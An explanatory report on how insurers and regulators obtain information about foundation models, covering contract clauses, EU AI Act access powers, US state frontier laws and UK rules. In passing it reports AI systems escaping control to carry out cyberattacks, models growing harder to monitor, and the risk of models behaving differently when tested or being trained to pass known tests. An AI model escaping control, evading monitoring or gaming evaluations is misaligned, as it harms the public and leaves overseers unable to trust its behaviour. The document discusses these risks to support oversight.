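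These insurers also face the risk of many customers using the same model. If 500 policyholders each have an independent 1 percent chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about five claims a year. If all 500 depend on one model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 500 at once. It can limit this risk by selling fewer policies for each model, but only if deployers know and disclose which model their products use.

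### Clauses worth asking for

A deployer that can negotiate should ask for terms that match how it uses the model. The draft wording below is for the insurer with the repair tool.

| Clause | Draft wording | The developer's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The developer will keep the named version available for 12 months and give 90 days' notice before changing or retiring it. | Old versions take up expensive computers, and a security flaw may need an immediate fix. |
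| Permission to test | The customer may test the service for accuracy, bias and changes of version. | Heavy testing can look like an attempt to copy the model. |
| Notice of faults | The developer will tell the customer within five business days of confirming a fault that makes the model materially less reliable at reading documents. | It cannot know which faults matter to each customer, and early notice may help attackers. |
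| Help with regulators | The developer will answer a regulator's reasonable questions within 30 days, directly and in confidence if it prefers. | Dozens of regulators might ask, and some cannot guarantee confidentiality. |
| Test evidence | The developer will supply the results of its tests on document reading, or an independent evaluator's report on them. | Detailed results can reveal trade secrets and weaknesses. |
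| Higher cap | The cap is five years' fees for losses from a fault the developer knew about and did not disclose. | The customer chose the use, and one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers. |
| Narrower customer indemnity | The customer does not indemnify the developer to the extent that a fault in the model caused the claim. | The customer's instructions and data shape every answer, so the cause may be impossible to separate. |

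Some of these objections are easy to meet. The fixed-version clause can allow urgent security fixes if the developer reports them the same day. The parties can agree to cap the number of test requests so that a routine check does not resemble copying. A developer that worries about trade secrets can send its evidence directly to the regulator, as insurance score vendors already do in some states.

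The objection to the narrower indemnity is stronger, because a blurred scan, a badly written instruction and a weakness in the model may together cause a wrong recommendation. The parties could name an independent expert in advance and keep each decision's inputs, outputs and model version number for three years. The insurer would need those records anyway if a policyholder complained.

The higher cap is probably the hardest clause to obtain, and it would let the deployer recover only $3 million of the $20 million. A small deployer that can get only one concession should ask for the fixed model version, because its test results may no longer apply once the model changes.

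## Regulator access to foundation models

A deployer that cannot get a developer's test results by contract cannot pass them on to a regulator. The regulator then has to ask the developer, and it needs a law that requires the developer to answer. The European Union has had such a law with enforceable penalties since August 2026. American and British law gives authorities more limited access to information about the models deployers use.

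### Asking the customer or asking the developer

Suppose an insurance regulator wants to know how often a foundation model misreads scanned repair bills. An insurer that uses the model can hand over its own test results, its instructions to the model and the developer's public system card. Whether it can provide more depends on its contract with the developer. If the contract gives the insurer no right to the developer's tests, the developer can decline to share them. The regulator can then penalize the insurer or make it stop using the model, but neither step produces the developer's test results. The threat of a ban also puts less pressure on a developer with customers in many industries than on a vendor that sells only to insurers.

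With direct access, a regulator does not have to rely on the customer's contract with the model provider, just as licensing removed that reliance for the rating bureaus. Many regulators can also use the same answer from the provider. But the regulator needs legal power over a company that may be based abroad, and staff who can understand what the company hands over.

### Two sets of documents under the EU AI Act

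The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and their developers "providers". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. *Article 53* of the Act requires them to keep two sets of documents up to date.

One set is for authorities, which receive it on request. It covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The other is for companies that build AI systems on the model, and the developer has to make it available to them. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents, which include:

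- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the developer's rules on acceptable use;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

This list does not include test results. The documents must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. An insurer could therefore learn the maximum document length the model accepts but not how often it misreads a table.

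The duty is also owed only to those who build AI systems. An insurer that connects a model to its claims system and writes its own instructions is probably building an AI system, so it can ask for the documents. An insurer that buys finished claims software is what the Act calls a "deployer", a narrower use of the word. In that case, the documents go to the software firm.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two further limits. Developers that release a model under a free and open license may not have to supply either set, unless the model is among the most advanced. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. An insurer that adapts a large model to its own past claims will use far less than that.

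### How the AI Office can open a model

The AI Office can put increasing pressure on a developer:

1. **Talk.** The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the office's first choice.
2. **Demand information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require the documents above and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act.
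3. **Evaluate the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The office must first consult a board of member states.
4. **Order changes.** The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
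5. **Impose a fine.** The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for refusing access.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model when it evaluates one, and it may change the system's state while the model runs. It can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. On paper, this is more access than Florida's reviewers get from a hurricane modeler.

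The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This makes it harder for the developer to recognize a test and respond to it differently, a known weakness of external testing. In Florida, by contrast, the vendor runs the model while the reviewers watch.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the past 12 months, and experts must keep the developer's secrets and protect the material they receive. The developer can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

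The AI Office has these powers to enforce the developer's own duties, not to test models for deployers. A €500 underpayment on a brake repair is not a systemic risk, and the AI Office does not conclude an evaluation by certifying that the model is fit to read repair bills.

A company that builds on a model can complain, however, if it believes the model's developer has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a dedicated channel for these complaints. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant give its views before deciding to close the proceedings. An insurer that never received its documents could use this channel, which probably gives it more recourse than its contract does.

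### How a national supervisor gets the information

A life insurer might price policies with a tool built on a foundation model. The Act lists setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance as a high-risk use, and the national financial supervisor will normally enforce the high-risk rules against insurers. The supervisor might be unable to finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model.

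*Article 75* of the EU AI Act lets a regulator get information about a foundation model even if the insurer's contract doesn't provide it. If the regulator has made all appropriate efforts and still can't get the information, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The office must enforce access and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The route covers only high-risk systems, so a supervisor investigating a car repair tool could not use it. The AI Office decides what is relevant, and it might send a description of some tests when the supervisor wanted the results. The supervisor must also keep the information confidential, so the insurer may still not learn what is wrong with the model it bought.

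Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single contact point. By March 2026, only eight had done so, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### What is in force in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus on AI. This law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August, but left the powers over model developers in place.

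| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model developers, for newly released models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; chatbots must tell users they are AI |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images without consent |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers' duties for models released before August 2025 |
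| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including life and health insurance pricing |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

A supervisor's request for help with a high-risk system will matter little before December 2027, because the high-risk rules do not apply until then.

The Commission has used its power to demand information. The first formal requests went out on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives a slightly later date and reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and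 copyright.

By October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

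There is no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model under its new powers, fined a developer or recalled a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In November a group of civil society organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond requests for information. In their open letter, which Uuk summarizes, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The American proposal for a vendor registry has the same weakness of relying on self-declaration.

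Checking would require staff, and according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain thinks the AI Office's planned staffing is inadequate. Pour Demain, one of the letter's organizers, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What life and health insurers still owe

Nothing the AI Office does to a developer relieves an insurer of its own duties. From December 2027, an insurer that uses a high-risk system to price life or health cover must:

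- follow the system's instructions for use, and assign competent people to oversee it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system, and explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them if they ask.

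The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision. GEICO faced the same duty with its four reason codes, and an insurer may again have to rely on what the vendor tells it.

The insurer must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. It has to describe how and for how long it will use the system, who might be harmed, and what it will do if something goes wrong. The Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. The insurer will have to send the results to its supervisor. It can write most of the assessment itself, but it will need information from the vendor to judge how the system might fail.

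A system already in use when these duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the omnibus clarified this grace period. An insurer thus has some reason to launch a tool before December 2027. But the exemption may not last, because replacing the underlying foundation model could count as a significant design change, even if the model's developer forced the replacement.

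The high-risk list does not include car and home insurance pricing or the handling of ordinary claims. European insurers answer for those uses mainly under insurance, consumer and data protection law.

### American laws on frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws on "frontier" developers, those that train the largest models. Both focus on catastrophes.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also send the office summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. The reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and developers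 may remove trade secrets from what they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The state can learn from these documents that a model helped someone attack a power grid, or how the developer plans to prevent such an attack. It has no general right under the law to examine the weights or to ask why the model misreads repair bills. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An insurer's $20 million in wrong payments does not meet that definition.

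New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department also regulates insurers and has told them that they cannot use the secrecy of a vendor's algorithm as an excuse. Sharing a department with the new office could help insurance examiners find out whom to ask, but the law does not assign insurance pricing to that office.

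The federal government has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024, the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its testers can see much more than a customer can, because developers may let them try a model without its usual safeguards. But the tests concentrate on national security, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and state insurance regulators have no right to the results.

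A Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed in September 2026 would go further. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A developer that broke one rule for 30 days could owe up to $7.5 million. The maximum EU fine is at least twice that, but the US penalty would keep growing until the violation ended.

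The federal government may override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump responded to the spread of state laws with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Supporters of overriding the laws argue that developers cannot comply with 50 different regimes. The states reply that Congress has passed nothing comparable to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress may be less willing to override state laws after the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI.

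Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally does not override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. A general federal AI law would therefore probably not override state rules on how insurers use models. It is less clear whether a state's demand on a software developer regulates "the business of insurance", so the planned vendor registry could be more vulnerable to being overridden than the duties on insurers.

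### Britain's regime for critical suppliers

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise those services. Their rules took effect in January 2025.

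A designated company must assess its own resilience, test how it would cope with a severe disruption and report major incidents. The regulators can demand information, commission an expert review, give directions and, as a last resort, restrict the company's services to financial firms. These powers do not depend on the company's contracts with banks or insurers.

The regime covers an AI developer only if the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any company. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Without a designation, regulators have to reach a developer through the firms they supervise.

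Designation would help most with outages. If thousands of insurers' claims tools stopped working on the same morning, the regulators would want to know how quickly the developer could restore them. A model that stayed online but misread bills would attract their attention only if the errors were serious enough to threaten many firms. Banks and insurers keep full responsibility for checking a supplier even after it is designated.

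### The systems compared

| System | Who may ask | What they see | How secrets are kept | After a refusal | May a deployer rely on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating bureau licensing | State insurance regulators | Claims data, methods, filings and the organization itself | Little to hide from member insurers | The bureau could lose its license | Yes, for the filed rates; later only for the loss cost |
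| Florida's hurricane commission | The commission and its specialists | Data, code and supervised runs | Closed sessions; copies collected afterwards | No acceptance, so no use in rate filings | Yes, for the hurricane part of a rate |
| Proposed NAIC registry | Regulators in participating states | Documents, validation results and change logs | Depends on each state's law | A possible ban on the model in property and casualty insurance | No |
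| EU AI Act | The AI Office; national authorities through it | Documents, test results, code and weights | Confidentiality duties on officials and experts | Fines; in serious cases, withdrawal of the model | No |
| California and New York | State offices | Safety plans and incident reports | Exemptions from public records; redactions | Civil penalties | No |
| Federal testing | The center at NIST, by agreement | Models before and after release | Terms of each agreement | No penalty under the 2024 agreements | No |
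| UK critical suppliers | Three financial regulators, after designation | Evidence about resilience and incidents | Legal limits on what regulators may disclose | Directions and limits on services | No |

In the two systems that let deployers rely on the authority's review, the authority reviewed something with a single purpose. Loss costs and hurricane estimates are used to set prices, and a specialist can assess whether they are sound for that purpose. The EU can examine a model in much more depth than the old insurance regulators could examine anything, but it checks for different faults.

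### The case for one shared inspection

If 400 insurers use the same foundation model and each spends 200 hours on general checks, such as whether it invents figures, they spend 80,000 hours in total. Ten specialists at a regulator would spend about 18,000 hours in a year, and with access to the weights and the developer's records they could look for faults that no customer can find. A shared inspection would replace only part of the insurers' work, because each would still need to test the model on its own cases. For a small insurer with no AI specialists, the shared inspection might be the only serious examination of the model done on its behalf.

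However, a general model has no single use for an inspector to approve. A failure rate of 1 percent might be safe in the repair tool if an adjuster checks every payment, but unacceptable in a tool that refuses treatment, and the inspector cannot know which one a customer will build. The inspector could instead report how well the model performs particular tasks, such as reading tables in scanned documents, and let the customer decide whether that is good enough. This seems to be the right answer to the objection, but it gives up the simple yes or no that makes Florida's system convenient.

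Frequent model releases are harder to deal with. If an inspection takes six months and the developer releases a new model every four months, the results will always describe an old version. An authority could inspect the developer's testing process every two years and rerun a fixed set of tests on each release, which would catch a sharp drop in accuracy. A developer that knew the tests could train its models to pass them, so the authority would need to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

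The work also needs specialists, who are scarce and well paid elsewhere. Florida has had trouble filling seats on a commission that reviews only a few hurricane models. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support its AI Office, but many of the people who know most about large models work for developers or did until recently, which counts against their independence. Staffing one shared body is easier than finding specialists for every insurance department. But a mistake by that body would do more harm, because it would affect every insurer that used the report, as ISO's judgments about inflation affected all its members.

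The last objection is that deployers would stop checking models themselves. The annuity insurers' request to rely on regulators' evaluations of vendors shows how quickly an inspection can replace a deployer's own checks. A report with failure rates is less likely to do this than a certificate. An insurer that learns a model misread 2 percent of tables knows what to test and still has to decide what to do about the result.

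A regulator's report on a model can help an insurer that uses the model only if the insurer is allowed to read it. The AI Act lets officials see more of a model than any insurance regulator has seen of a vendor's product, but it gives deployers no general right to learn what the officials find. The AI Office could discover a serious weakness in how a model reads documents while hundreds of insurers continued to use it for that purpose. Authorities could keep the code and weights secret and still tell customers which version they tested, what errors it made and how often.
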